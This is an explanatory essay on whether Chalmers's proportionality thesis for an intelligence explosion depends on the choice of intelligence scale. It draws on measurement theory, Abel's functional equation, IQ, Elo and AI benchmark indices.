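# Choosing a scale of intelligence for the claim that smarter designers make proportionately smarter machines

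## The proportionality thesis and the kinds of scale it could use

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design machines more intelligent than themselves, those machines do the same, and their successors soon become far more intelligent than humans. The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design a better machine than any human could. The same reasoning would apply to that machine and its successors.

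Good's argument leaves open how much each machine improves on the last. If the improvements shrink fast enough, a line of machines can improve forever and still gain almost nothing overall. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills this gap with the assumption that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". He calls this the proportionality thesis.

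"Proportionate" has a definite meaning only if intelligence is measured in numbers, and there is no agreed way to do that. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, record the resulting objection that growth may look exponential on one measure but linear on another, such as a logarithmic scale. How strong this objection is depends on exactly what the thesis says and what kind of scale it needs.

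### Where the thesis enters the argument

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is far more intelligent than any human, which he suggests could mean at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His argument has three premises: there will be AI (the equivalence premise); if there is AI, there will be AI+ (the extension premise); and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ (the amplification premise). Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop.

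For simplicity, he also assumes that some measure assigns an intelligence value to every system, human or artificial. He assumes that this value depends only on behaviour, so the argument can proceed without settling whether machines are conscious. He also assumes that running the same system on faster hardware does not make it more intelligent.

The amplification premise is based on Good's reasoning. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Chalmers counts one system as "significantly" more intelligent than another if the difference is at least δ. Suppose that because AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ, it can create something at least δ more intelligent than anything AI₀ could create. AI₀ could create AI₁, so AI₁ can create a machine, AI₂, that is at least δ more intelligent than AI₁. The same step leads from AI₂ to AI₃, and so on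 up to superintelligence.

Most of this argument is definition and logic. Its substantive part is the supposition that a significantly better designer can create significantly better systems. That supposition depends on the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers calls the most crucial assumption in the argument. He lists several ways the thesis could fail. There may be an upper limit to intelligence, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation is followed by 5% in the next, then 2.5%, halving each time. With those gains, every generation would improve on the last, but none would ever be more than about 21% above the starting level.

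### Two versions of the thesis

Let x be a designer's level of intelligence, and let f(x) be its design ability, the level of the best system it can build. The function f is called the design function. Good's argument must start with a designer that can build something more intelligent than itself, so that f(x) is greater than x. The proportionality thesis adds a claim about how f(x) rises with x, which Chalmers has stated in two different ways.

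One version is additive, meaning that it compares differences in intelligence. *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers's response to 26 commentaries on his paper, states the thesis as the claim that a designer better by δ can build systems better by δ. In the notation above, this is f(x + d) ≥ f(x) + d. An exchange with the computer scientist Drew McDermott confirms that Chalmers meant differences. McDermott had objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the one before, approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions already exclude such a series, since every machine in the line must be ahead of its creator by at least the same positive δ. He is right about the definitions, but, as he grants, they leave open whether machines that satisfy them will keep appearing.

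The thesis can also be stated as a ratio. In the formal part of the 2010 paper, which extends the argument to capacities other than intelligence, Chalmers compares two systems by dividing one's level by the other's. If one designer's level is r times another's, its design ability must be at least r times as great: f(rx) ≥ r·f(x), for any r above 1. This version is the natural reading of the percentages Chalmers uses elsewhere. Even in the reply, he returns to percentages at one point. A teacher in an audience at Berkeley had suggested a parallel argument for a "teaching explosion", in which superb teachers train still better ones. Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10% better can produce pupils who are 10% better at the same activity.

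The two versions imply very different rates of growth. If the human designers score 100 and their first machine scores 110, the additive version implies that the next three machines score at least 120, 130 and 140. The ratio version implies scores of at least 121, about 133 and about 146. Reaching 10,000, a hundred times the human level, takes at most 990 generations of machines under the additive version and at most 49 under the ratio version.

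David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, draws a parallel distinction for growth over time. In relative terms, a change from 1 to 2 equals a change from 2 to 4, while in absolute terms it equals a change from 2 to 3. He takes the intelligence explosion hypothesis to require faster than linear growth. But the additive version of the proportionality thesis guarantees only linear growth across generations. Faster growth would need larger steps than the thesis guarantees, or shorter generations, and Chalmers does expect machines to get through generations faster than humans do.

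In the 2010 paper, the move to ratios answers a possible objection. An opponent could accept that every machine is ahead of its creator by δ and still deny that any number of such steps adds up to the distance between AI+ and AI++. Chalmers blocks this by stipulating that δ is a ratio and that AI++ is some fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times. The fixed target seems to matter more here than the switch to ratios, because repeatedly adding the same positive amount, or multiplying by the same number above 1, will eventually pass any finite value. But whether a hundred times human intelligence amounts to superintelligence or only a modest improvement depends on the measure, so Chalmers also requires a measure on which the multiple is large enough. He imposes the same condition when he weakens the thesis. He says it can hold for only a limited class of systems over a limited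 number of generations, so long as that number is enough to reach superintelligence.

### The warning about rescaling

Chalmers wrote that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Rescaling changes the values assigned to systems but keeps the systems in the same order. So two people could rank every machine ever built in the same order of intelligence and still disagree about whether the proportionality thesis is true.

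Chalmers's remedy is to restrict the argument to measures that match our intuitive sense of intelligence well enough for the conclusion to express the intuitive claim that there will be AI far beyond the human level. This excludes some scales, such as one that puts a factor of a hundred between two nearly identical chess programs. But Chalmers does not say which measures qualify, and intuition is a much better guide to the order of intelligences than to the distances between them. Nearly everyone would rank a mouse below a chimpanzee and a chimpanzee below a physicist, but far fewer would say which gap is larger, let alone by what factor.

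The spacing matters because Chalmers's positive case for the thesis rests on it. He argues that proportionality has some plausibility, "at least given an intuitive intelligence measure", and gives Alan Turing as an example. Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing of importance, although the difference in their design capacity was relatively small. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, before the easy discoveries had run out. He adds that it confuses intelligence with the ability to design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing and much less capable of designing such systems. He also objects that the difference between Turing and an average person was not obviously small. Calling that difference small and the difference in their designs large already assumes a spacing. Someone who judges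 designers by what they design will call both differences enormous, and the example then no longer shows a small cause with a large effect.

Daniel Dennett, another commentator, worried instead that any measure humans devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers answers that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion on it would still matter enormously. That is a fair reply about what a measure should cover, but it doesn't help determine how far apart the values on the scale should be.

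### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), by the psychologist S. S. Stevens. He was responding to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that had debated for seven years whether anyone can measure human sensation, without resolving its disagreement. Stevens proposed that measurement is the assignment of numerals to things according to rules, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale. Each kind is defined by the changes one can make to a scale's numbers without losing information.

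On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers means anything. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where any set of numbers that keeps the minerals in the same order works equally well.

On an interval scale, the sizes of differences also mean something. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. The zero and the unit are conventions, so both can be changed, as they are when people convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Calendar dates are also on an interval scale.

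On a ratio scale, multiples are also meaningful, because the zero is not set by convention. Length and temperature in kelvins, which starts from absolute zero, are examples. The only permitted change is to multiply every value by the same positive number, as in converting feet to inches. When the air warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the Celsius number doubles, but the physical temperature rises by only about 3.5%, from 283.15 to 293.15 kelvins. The difference is ten degrees on both scales.

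Stevens adds that only ratio scales properly allow a logarithm, the rescaling Chalmers mentions. On a scale with an arbitrary zero, the logarithm of a value depends on where the zero is placed.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes drew a test for numerical claims from this classification. In *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* (1959), he compares two statements about the sun. The statement that its mass is greater than 10⁶ is neither true nor false until someone names a unit, whereas the statement that its mass is at least ten times the earth's is true in every unit. Suppes and Zinnes give the general rule in *Basic Measurement Theory* (1963), which is that a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every change the scale permits.

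Their example is temperature. If yesterday's high was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 110, today's figure is 1.10 times yesterday's. In Celsius the ratio is 1.15, so the claim "1.10 times as hot" depends on the choice of scale. Ratios between differences are the same on both scales. If the highs on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

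Suppes also applied the test to intelligence. He imagined a psychologist who divides each person's score on an ordinal test of ability by their age and predicts that the person with the lower result will have the lower IQ. If one subject scores 3 at age 7 and another scores 7 at age 12, the younger subject has the lower result, 3/7 against 7/12. But the scores are only ordinal, so the psychologist could just as well have used 6 instead of 3, since 6 is still below 7. The younger subject would then have the higher result, so dividing these scores by age gives no sound basis for the prediction.

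By the same test, the additive version of the proportionality thesis requires an interval scale, with designers and their designs both on it. Moving the zero shifts both by the same amount, and changing the unit stretches the designer's gain and the design's gain by the same factor, so the comparison between them does not change. The ratio version requires a ratio scale, because moving the zero can turn constant percentage gains into shrinking ones. On an ordinal scale, rescaling can change whether either version is true.

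AI and AI+ require only a scale that ranks systems, because they are defined by where a system ranks relative to the human level. AI++, or superintelligence, also requires a way to compare distances, because it must be "as far beyond" the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Suppose a mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent human scores 10. Superintelligence then begins at 19 if distance means difference, or at 100 if it means ratio.

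### What intelligence scores can support

Stevens classed existing scales of intelligence as ordinal, like the scale of mineral hardness, and Suppes also gave intelligence as an example of ordinal measurement. Stevens wrote that intelligence scales "try to approximate interval scales" and that nobody needs to define zero intelligence. On his account, the measures psychologists used in his day could not support the ratio version of the thesis, and they could support the additive version only to the extent that they approximated interval scales. Psychologists routinely compute averages from ordinal scores. Strictly they should not, but Stevens saw little point in forbidding it because the results are often fruitful. An average may still help to predict school grades when the spacing between scores is somewhat distorted, but the same distortion is a much more serious problem for a thesis about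 equal steps repeated over dozens of generations.

In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Joel Michell (2008) goes further. Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, assumes that psychological attributes are quantities, and Michell thinks its practitioners rarely treat this as something to investigate. Otto Hölder had provided tools for investigating it in 1901, when he published axioms stating what makes an attribute a quantity, three years before Charles Spearman's paper on the objective measurement of general intelligence. Intelligence may still have quantitative structure, but Michell's criticism means that the long use of intelligence scores is poor evidence that it does.

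The choice of scale is just as open for machines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that even if everyone agreed on a single ranking of all AI systems by intelligence, it would still be very unclear how to assign numbers to them. Returns might increase on one scale and diminish on another. Stevens's paper contains a simple check for a proposed measure. If you can square all the scores and the measure still does everything it did before, it is not even an interval scale. Squaring leaves a ranking of machines unchanged. It remains an open question whether there is any measure of intelligence for which squaring the scores would lose something true about the machines.

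## What changes and what survives when the scale changes

Squaring the scores of machines at levels 100, 110 and 121 gives 10,000, 12,100 and 14,641. Each generation now improves by 21% instead of 10%, but the percentage is still constant, so the ratio version of the proportionality thesis still holds. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines show shrinking percentage gains. The thesis therefore survives some rescalings but not others, and the design function can be used to work out which.

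### The design function and what it assumes

The design function f maps a designer's level to the level of the best system it can build. It comes from the formal part of Chalmers's 2010 paper. For any measure G of a capacity, he defines a measure G′, the highest level of G that a system can build into another system. G′ is a property of an individual system, so writing it as a function of level, f(x), assumes that any two designers at the same level have the same design ability.

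That assumption is easy to doubt. If Thorstad is right about Turing's contemporaries, it fails for humans. A designer with more computers can probably build more than an equally intelligent designer with fewer, and one who starts later may find that others have already made the easy improvements. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* discusses a growth equation from the economist Charles Jones in which the rate of progress depends on the number of researchers as well as on existing knowledge, and in which new ideas get harder to find. The design function leaves out all these circumstances, so it describes a line of machines only if they stay roughly constant or the measure of level already accounts for them.

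Rescaling changes the formula for the design function f without changing any machine. If a rescaling φ replaces every level x by φ(x), the same designers still build the same systems, so a designer now at φ(x) builds a system at φ(f(x)). For example, if every machine is 10% better than its designer on the original scale, then f(x) = 1.1x. On the squared scale the function becomes g(y) = 1.21y, and on the scale of natural logarithms it becomes g(u) = u + 0.0953.

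### How the logarithm links the two versions

The ratio version of the thesis is f(rx) ≥ r·f(x) for any r above 1. Dividing both sides by rx gives f(rx)/(rx) ≥ f(x)/x. Since f(x)/x is the ratio of a design's intelligence to its designer's, the ratio version means that this ratio never falls as x rises.

The additive version is f(x + d) ≥ f(x) + d for any positive d. Subtracting x + d from both sides gives f(x + d) − (x + d) ≥ f(x) − x. This means that the margin by which a design beats its designer, f(x) − x, never falls as x increases.

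On any one scale with positive levels, the ratio version is the stronger claim, as long as machines score higher than their designers. If every designer can produce a machine that scores at least 10% higher than itself, the margin is at least 10 points at level 100 and at least 100 points at level 1,000. But if every machine scores exactly 10 points above its designer, the additive version is true because the margin never falls, while the ratio version is false because the gain shrinks from 10% at level 100 to 1% at level 1,000.

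Logarithms turn multiples into differences, and this links the two versions. Let u = log x, and let g be the design function on the logarithmic scale, so that g(u) = log f(x). Taking logarithms of both sides of the ratio version gives

log f(rx) ≥ log f(x) + log r.

The designer at rx has the logarithmic level u + log r. If we write d for log r, the inequality becomes g(u + d) ≥ g(u) + d, which is the additive version. So the ratio version on x is the additive version on log x, and Chalmers's two statements of his thesis make the same claim about different scales. Anyone who accepts the additive version on some scale has also accepted the ratio version on the exponential of that scale.

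### Rescalings that leave each version true

Changing the unit or zero point of the scale does not affect whether the additive version is true. The same holds for the ratio version when those changes are made to log x. Moving the zero of log x multiplies x by a constant, and changing the unit of log x raises x to a power. The ratio version therefore keeps its truth value under every rescaling of the form c·xᵏ, with c and k positive.

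The ratio version therefore needs slightly less than a ratio scale in Stevens's sense, because squaring every level doesn't affect whether it holds. Squaring does turn a 10% gain into a 21% gain, and it moves the superintelligence in Chalmers's example from a hundred times the human level to ten thousand times. These changes cancel out in his formula for the number of generations needed, which is the logarithm of the target multiple to the base δ. The formula gives 48.3 on either scale, which rounds up to 49 generations.

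Moving the zero, however, can make the ratio version fail for a line of machines that satisfied it exactly before. If the zero moves up by 50 points, the levels 100, 110, 121 and 133.1 become 50, 60, 71 and 83.1. The percentage gains, which were all 10%, become 20%, 18.3% and 17.0%.

The additive version needs slightly less than an interval scale. *Basic Measurement Theory* describes a scale between ordinal and interval, called hyperordinal, on which the order of differences is meaningful but their exact sizes are not. In its example, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 can become 1, 2, 5 and 15, because the gaps between them keep the same order of size. The additive version only compares gaps with each other, so a scale that fixes the order of all the gaps, including ties, is enough.

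Other rescalings can affect the additive version in only one direction. If designs beat their designers, a rescaling that stretches the top of the scale more than the bottom, as an exponential does, cannot make a true additive version false, because it enlarges later gains at least as much as earlier ones. A rescaling that compresses the top, as a logarithm does, can make it false. A defender of the thesis therefore benefits from a scale that stretches the top, and a critic from one that compresses it, even if they agree about what every machine can do.

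### Growth without limit and growth towards a ceiling

Two lines of machines show how much a change of scale can matter. In the 10% line, each machine is 10% better than its designer. In the halving line, each machine is half as far from level 200 as its designer.

| Generation | 10% line: level | 10% line: natural logarithm | Halving line: level | Halving line: 100/(200 − level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
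| 0 | 100 | 4.605 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 110 | 4.700 | 150 | 2 |
| 2 | 121 | 4.796 | 175 | 4 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 4.891 | 187.5 | 8 |

On the logarithmic scale, the successive gains in the 10% line are 2.07%, 2.03% and 1.99%, so returns measured in percentages are diminishing. But the logarithm rises by the same 0.0953 in every generation, so it eventually passes any number. By generation 49 it has slightly more than doubled, while the original level has grown more than a hundredfold.

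Taking logarithms a second time gives 1.527, 1.548, 1.568 and 1.587. The differences now shrink too, from 0.0205 to 0.0201 to 0.0197, so both versions of the thesis fail. But the numbers still rise without limit, so the failure of either version does not prove that improvement levels off.

The halving line never gets past 200, and both versions fail on its original scale. On the scale 100/(200 − x), the levels keep doubling and both versions hold. The new scale keeps all the machines in the same order, because a higher x means a smaller distance to 200 and so a larger result. A system at a hundred times the starting level on the new scale is at 199 on the old one, and the seventh generation passes it. A hundredfold gain on the new scale could therefore be a modest improvement that the new scale makes look large, which is the case Chalmers's condition on the measure is meant to exclude.

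Neither bounded nor unbounded scales are especially artificial. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a system's reliability, which engineers can express as the percentage of correct answers or as the average time between failures. If successive systems answer 90%, 95% and 97.5% of questions correctly, they make one mistake in every 10, 20 and 40 questions respectively. The percentage cannot exceed 100, but the number of questions per mistake can keep doubling as long as the error rate keeps halving. If the error rate reaches zero, that number becomes infinite, which means only that the system answers every question correctly.

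A scale can also create the appearance of a ceiling. On the scale 200 − 10,000/x, the 10% line reads 100, 109.1, 117.4 and 124.9, and it never reaches 200. But no system on the original scale corresponds to 200 on this one, so the machines still overtake every system that has a finite original level. A ceiling is real if there is a possible system that the line never overtakes. In the halving line, if a system at level 200 is possible, the machines never match it. The scale 100/(200 − x) hides this ceiling because it leaves out every system at or above 200, and a system at exactly 200 has no score because calculating one would require dividing by zero. If no system at 200 or above is possible, the machines eventually overtake every possible system, and the ceiling is only a result of the choice of scale.

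### The 10%, 5%, 2.5% series again

Chalmers's series of halving gains has much the same structure as the halving line. Starting from 100, its levels are 110, 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9, and they approach a ceiling of about 121.4. A scale based on the reciprocal of the distance to the ceiling gives 1, 1.9, 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2. The percentage gains on that scale rise from about 88% towards 100%, so the series now satisfies the thesis, although Chalmers presents it as a way for the thesis to fail and the machines themselves are no better than before. Whether the series is a disappointment depends on what a system at 121.4 could do and whether anything better is possible.

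Percentage gains can shrink without producing a ceiling. Suppose the gains are 10% divided by the number of the generation: 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. The first two gains are the same as in Chalmers's series, but these levels rise without limit, though extremely slowly. Doubling the starting level takes more than 600 generations, and multiplying it by a hundred takes about 6 × 10¹⁹. At one generation per second, that is more than a hundred times the age of the universe. For any practical purpose, this line of machines is as disappointing as one with a ceiling, and it is more useful to know how many generations it needs to reach a given level than whether it has a limit.

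A claim about growth over time can depend on the scale in the same way. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) argues against Good that designing machines may show diminishing returns like those seen in chess. If the rate of increase of intelligence is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence at time T grows like T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth, and the post concludes that there would be no explosion. But on a scale that is the exponential of the post's scale, the same machines' growth outruns every exponential, because T log T eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of T. To support its conclusion, the post would need to give a reason to prefer its scale or say what the machines would be able to do at each date.

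### Abel's equation and a scale on which every gain is equal

For a single line of machines, a scale with equal gains is easy to find, since each machine can be assigned the number of its generation. The proportionality thesis is harder to satisfy because the same scale has to work for all designers, including any whose level falls between two generations.

The mathematics of this problem goes back to the nineteenth-century Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel. His functional equation, an equation whose unknown is a function, is

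α(f(x)) = α(x) + 1.

Here f is a known function and α is the unknown. If f is a design function, α is a rescaling on which every designer's best design is exactly one unit better than the designer. *Strictly nonexpansive, strictly monotone quasi graph-additive functions* (Kiss, 2026) calls α the Abel function of f.

For the halving line, we can construct a solution by giving level 100 the number 0 and level 150, its best design, the number 1. We can number the levels between them in any way that rises continuously from 0 to 1. Each level between 150 and 175 is the best design of exactly one level between 100 and 150, so it gets that designer's number plus one. The same rule gives the numbers for levels between 175 and 187.5, and so on. For example, a designer at 125 can build a system at 162.5, so if the designer has the number 0.4, the system gets 1.4.

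This works for a very wide class of design functions. Beckebanze and Keady (2014) state the theorem in *On functional equations leading to exact solutions for standing internal waves*. It requires f to be continuous, which means that a slightly better designer never produces a sudden jump in the best design. It also requires f to be strictly increasing, so that better designers can build better systems, and f(x) to be greater than x at every level, so that every designer can build something better than itself. A continuous, increasing solution α then exists, and the numbers chosen for the first step determine it everywhere else.

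The theorem applies whether the levels run to infinity or only up to a finite bound that no level reaches. In their study of waves inside a fluid, Beckebanze and Keady consider a basin whose floor rises to meet the surface at a corner. A beam of waves bounces between the floor and the surface, and its distance from the corner shrinks by the same proportion each time it returns to the surface. These steps are equal when measured by the logarithm of that distance. The halving line follows the same rule, with level 200 in place of the corner.

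For the halving line, one solution is the base-2 logarithm of 100/(200 − x). For the 10% line, one solution is the base-1.1 logarithm of x/100. On these Abel scales, the generations of both lines are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, although only the halving line has a ceiling on its original scale. Percentage growth is just as easy to get. Raising 2 to the power of each number makes both lines double every generation, and using 1.1 instead of 2 makes them grow by 10%.

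So if any scale that preserves the order of systems is allowed, the proportionality thesis adds almost nothing to the claim that each generation improves. When f is continuous and increasing, and every design is better than its designer, some scale makes the additive version exactly true and another makes the ratio version exactly true. Conversely, if the additive version holds on some scale and the first designer can build something better than itself, then every better designer can improve on itself by at least the same margin on that scale. The thesis still rules out some possibilities on every scale, such as a range of levels over which better designers can build nothing better than worse ones could, but it doesn't rule out any slowing down. The same difficulty threatens measures of other capacities if they only have to put systems in the right order.

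Growth on the Abel scale is poor evidence for an explosion, because constructing the scale requires already knowing f. It is like measuring a journey in days of walking, so that a walker covers exactly one unit a day even when tired. To learn whether the walker is slowing down, one needs a measure of distance that does not depend on the walker's progress. Likewise, the thesis becomes a real prediction once someone chooses a scale for independent reasons and finds that the gains on it do not shrink.

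Requiring equal gains does not determine a single scale. In the halving line, a system at 125 could be numbered 0.1 or 0.9 instead of 0.4, as long as its best design was numbered 1.1 or 1.9. An extra requirement can remove this freedom. *Abel's Functional Equation and Interrelations* (Finch, 2025) considers functions f(x) whose values are always below x, so x could stand for a machine's error rate. Under certain further conditions on f, exactly one solution, apart from an added constant, is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. For instance, if f(x) = x/(1 + x), an error rate of 1 falls to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and the convex solution, 1/x, numbers these levels 1, 2, 3 and 4. But whether a graph is convex depends on how the levels are spaced along its horizontal axis, so the requirement picks out a new scale only for someone who already trusts the spacing of the old one.

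### What no rescaling alters

Rescaling by definition preserves the order of systems, and some important facts about a line of machines depend only on that order. One is whether a designer can build anything better than itself. Another is the level, if any, at which improvement stops. At that level the best design only matches its designer, so f(x) = x. Rescaling gives equal levels equal numbers, so the two still match on any other scale that covers that level.

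The number of generations needed to reach a landmark, such as proving a given theorem, also stays the same. Suppose a theorem requires a system at level 130. In the 10% line, the third machine, at 133.1, is the first to prove it. On the logarithmic scale, the landmark is at 4.868 and the third machine is at 4.891, so that machine is still the first to reach it. Squaring the levels, or putting them on an Abel scale, changes the numbers for both the machine and the landmark but leaves the count at three.

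The date when machines reach a landmark also survives, because it depends only on how many generations come before it and how long each one takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the generation time. If a landmark is 49 generations away and each takes a year, the machines reach it in 49 years. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they reach it in just under ten. These figures are in calendar time, which has an agreed unit, and the only measure of intelligence they require is a way to tell when a machine has reached the landmark.

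Changing the scale can change the shape of the growth curve. Doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, becomes exponential on the logarithm of the original scale and linear on the logarithm of that logarithm. Whether growth reaches infinity by a given date is more robust. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that if a measure rises to infinity by some date, its logarithm does so by the same date, so choosing between those two scales cannot affect whether such growth occurs. But some rescalings turn an unbounded measure into a bounded one. Questions per mistake can rise to infinity, for example, while the percentage of correct answers cannot exceed 100. Both the shape of the curve and whether it reaches infinity by a given date therefore depend on more than the order in which a scale ranks levels of intelligence.

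A claim of "diminishing returns" can be true on one scale and false on another, whether it means shrinking percentages or shrinking differences. Chalmers expects a 10% increase in intelligence-related capacities to lead to next-generation gains "significantly greater than 10%", while a critic may expect gains well below 10%. If they use different scales, they could both be right about the same machines. Rescaling could not remove their disagreement if they predicted different dates, or different numbers of generations, for reaching the same landmark.

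## IQ, benchmark indices and Elo: scales built from tests and contests

Most numerical measures of ability come from tests and contests. IQ tests and AI benchmarks rank people or models by how many questions they get right, and chess ratings rank players by whom they beat. Each method then turns the ranking into scores. Whether the gains of successive machines look steady or shrinking depends on how the method sets the gaps between scores.

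### How IQ turns ranks into points

IQ, short for "intelligence quotient", was originally a child's estimated mental age divided by their actual age and multiplied by 100. An eight-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old scored 150, because their mental age was 50% higher than their actual age.

To set a modern IQ scale, testers give the test to a large sample, rank the raw scores, and fit the ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. The person in the middle gets 100. Someone who outscores 84% of people gets 115, while outscoring 97.7% gives 130 and outscoring 99.87% gives 145.

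A person with an IQ of 150 is not 50% more intelligent than a person with an IQ of 100, because the scale's mean and standard deviation are conventions, and other conventions give other ratios. With a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 833 and 500, a difference of 67%. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they would score 3.33 and 0. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that a high scorer on that last scale would be "infinitely" smarter than average. IQ therefore cannot support the ratio version of the proportionality thesis.

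IQ is little better suited to the additive version of the claim. The gap between 100 and 115 equals the gap between 130 and 145 only because testers chose to fit scores to a bell curve. If they had instead recorded the percentage of people each person outscored, the lower gap would be 34 percentage points and the upper one about 2. Both scales rank people in the same order, and the test answers give no reason to prefer either.

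A scale made from ranks also has an upper limit. With about eight billion people alive, the highest possible rank is one in eight billion, which is 6.33 standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of about 195. The computer scientist Julian Togelius (2023) notes in a blog post, *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity*, that nobody can have an IQ of 500, however many questions they get right. On the bell curve, 500 would correspond to about one person in 10¹⁵⁶.

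Chalmers's argument begins at this ceiling. A machine that outscored every human would be at the top of the scale, and so would all its successors, however much better they were. Adding machines to the population would extend the scale, but then scores would depend on how many machines of each kind existed, so a company could raise everyone else's IQ by making a billion copies of a weak model.

Ranking people against their contemporaries can hide progress too. During the twentieth century, raw scores rose by the equivalent of about three IQ points per decade, yet the average stayed at 100 because publishers reset it with each new version of a test. A line of designers could likewise improve for centuries without any change in their average IQ.

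### One formula for test questions and chess games

Psychologists have a more informative way to score tests, which takes account of how hard each question is. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* describes this method, item response theory, as a way of distinguishing true ability from test difficulty. In its simplest form, a person of ability θ who faces a question of difficulty b has this chance of answering correctly:

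P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)).

This is a logistic function, whose graph is an S-shaped curve. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. The odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal e^(θ − b), so each extra unit of ability multiplies a person's odds on every question by about 2.72.

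Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength, have the same form. Leaving draws aside, a player rated R_A beats a player rated R_B with probability

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

The opponent's rating replaces the question's difficulty. Otherwise the two formulas differ only in their units, and one unit of ability in the first equals about 174 Elo points. Neither scale has a natural zero, because both formulas depend only on differences. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty, or to every rating, does not change the predictions.

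### When rescaling changes a finding about people

The choice of scale has affected research on schoolchildren. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2013) studied reading scores from two American surveys of young children. When the scores are treated as an interval scale, the gap between black and white pupils grows after the children start school. Bond and Lang rescaled the scores without changing the children's order. In one survey, plausible rescalings reversed the growth of the gap, and in the other they greatly reduced it in the early years. Bond and Lang concluded that all the growth up to first grade probably came from decisions about the scale.

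This can happen because the gaps being compared lie on different parts of the scale. Children read better as they get older, so the gap in kindergarten lies lower on the scale than the gap in third grade. Stretching the top of the scale enlarges the later gap more than the earlier one. The additive version of the proportionality thesis also compares gains at low levels with gains at high ones, but over a range that extends far beyond any human.

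Bond and Lang's result concerns scales that fix only the order of scores. Michell makes the more basic objection that psychometricians rarely check whether abilities are quantities at all. If abilities are not quantities, there may be no correct spacing between scores, however good the test.

Item response theory suggests a way to show that two gaps in ability are equal. Suppose Ann has the same chance of answering a hard question correctly as Ben has on a medium one, and Ben has the same chance on the hard question as Cara has on the medium one. If the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty, Ann's lead over Ben and Ben's lead over Cara both equal the difference in difficulty between the two questions. This holds as long as the chance of success rises with ability minus difficulty, whether or not the curve is logistic, so the equality comes from the pattern of answers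 and not from a convention like the bell curve.

The assumption can also turn out to be false. If Ann's lead over Ben makes up for the step between two other questions but Ben's lead over Cara does not, then success does not depend only on ability minus difficulty. Looking for such failures is the kind of test that Michell says is missing.

But many real tests are not this simple. Some questions separate strong candidates from weak ones much more sharply than others, so most applications of item response theory give each question a slope as well as a difficulty. A given lead in ability then no longer makes up for a fixed increase in difficulty, and the spacing of scores depends more on the curve the psychologist assumes. Even a test that passed every check would measure only the ability to answer questions like the ones on it.

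### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark, a standard set of tasks for AI models, is useful only for a limited time. Early models score close to zero on it and later ones score close to 100%, so it cannot separate models within either group. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which uses the formula

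score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is the same logistic function as before. The slope α_b is how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that this slope depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to capability near that level and insensitive elsewhere, while one whose questions vary widely in difficulty responds more gently over a wider range.

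A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks.

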